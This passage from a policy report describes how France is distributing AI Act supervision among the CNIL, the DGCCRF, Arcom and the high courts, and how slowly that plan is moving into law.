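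The CNIL took its own steps in the suggested direction. In January 2023 it announced an AI department with five staff. MLex's *French data watchdog announces support plan to implement GDPR, AI Act* (2026) reports that the CNIL planned measures during 2026 to help public and private bodies comply with both regulations.

The government chose a more dispersed system of supervision. In September 2025, the finance ministry's directorates for consumer protection (DGCCRF) and enterprise (DGE) set out a draft plan involving 17 authorities (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the CNIL would oversee 15 kinds of use, the DGCCRF 14 and the broadcasting and online regulator Arcom 7. The CNIL's share includes biometrics, employment, policing and border control, which are among the uses that matter most for civil liberties.

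Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* explains that the DGCCRF, a ministry directorate, would coordinate the authorities instead of the CNIL and act as France's single point of contact, while the DGE would handle strategy. The government thus accepted the argument for using existing regulators but not for putting the CNIL in charge of them. This keeps the CNIL closer to its traditional role, but it also means that the tension between rights and innovation will often arise between institutions.

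The plan would also have the Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation (the highest court for civil and criminal cases) and the Cour des comptes supervise AI that courts use. That protects judges from outside interference, but the Conseil d'État would oversee a field in which it builds and uses tools itself.

France has been slow to put the plan into law. The EU deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025, and more than five months later *EU AI Act Implementation* listed France among the countries that had missed it. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a bill adapting French law to EU rules stated in February 2026 that the Act applied to AI systems but did not yet say who would enforce it. Senators were waiting for a government amendment. The Sénat later adopted the bill at first reading.

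That is probably the bill discussed in actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, an undated article that is the latest known source on its status. When the article was published, Parliament had still not adopted the bill, and the government had introduced another, with 52 articles, that also covers the AI Act. More than four years after the Conseil d'État urged the government to prepare its AI supervisor as early as possible, France does not appear to have assigned that role to any authority by law.
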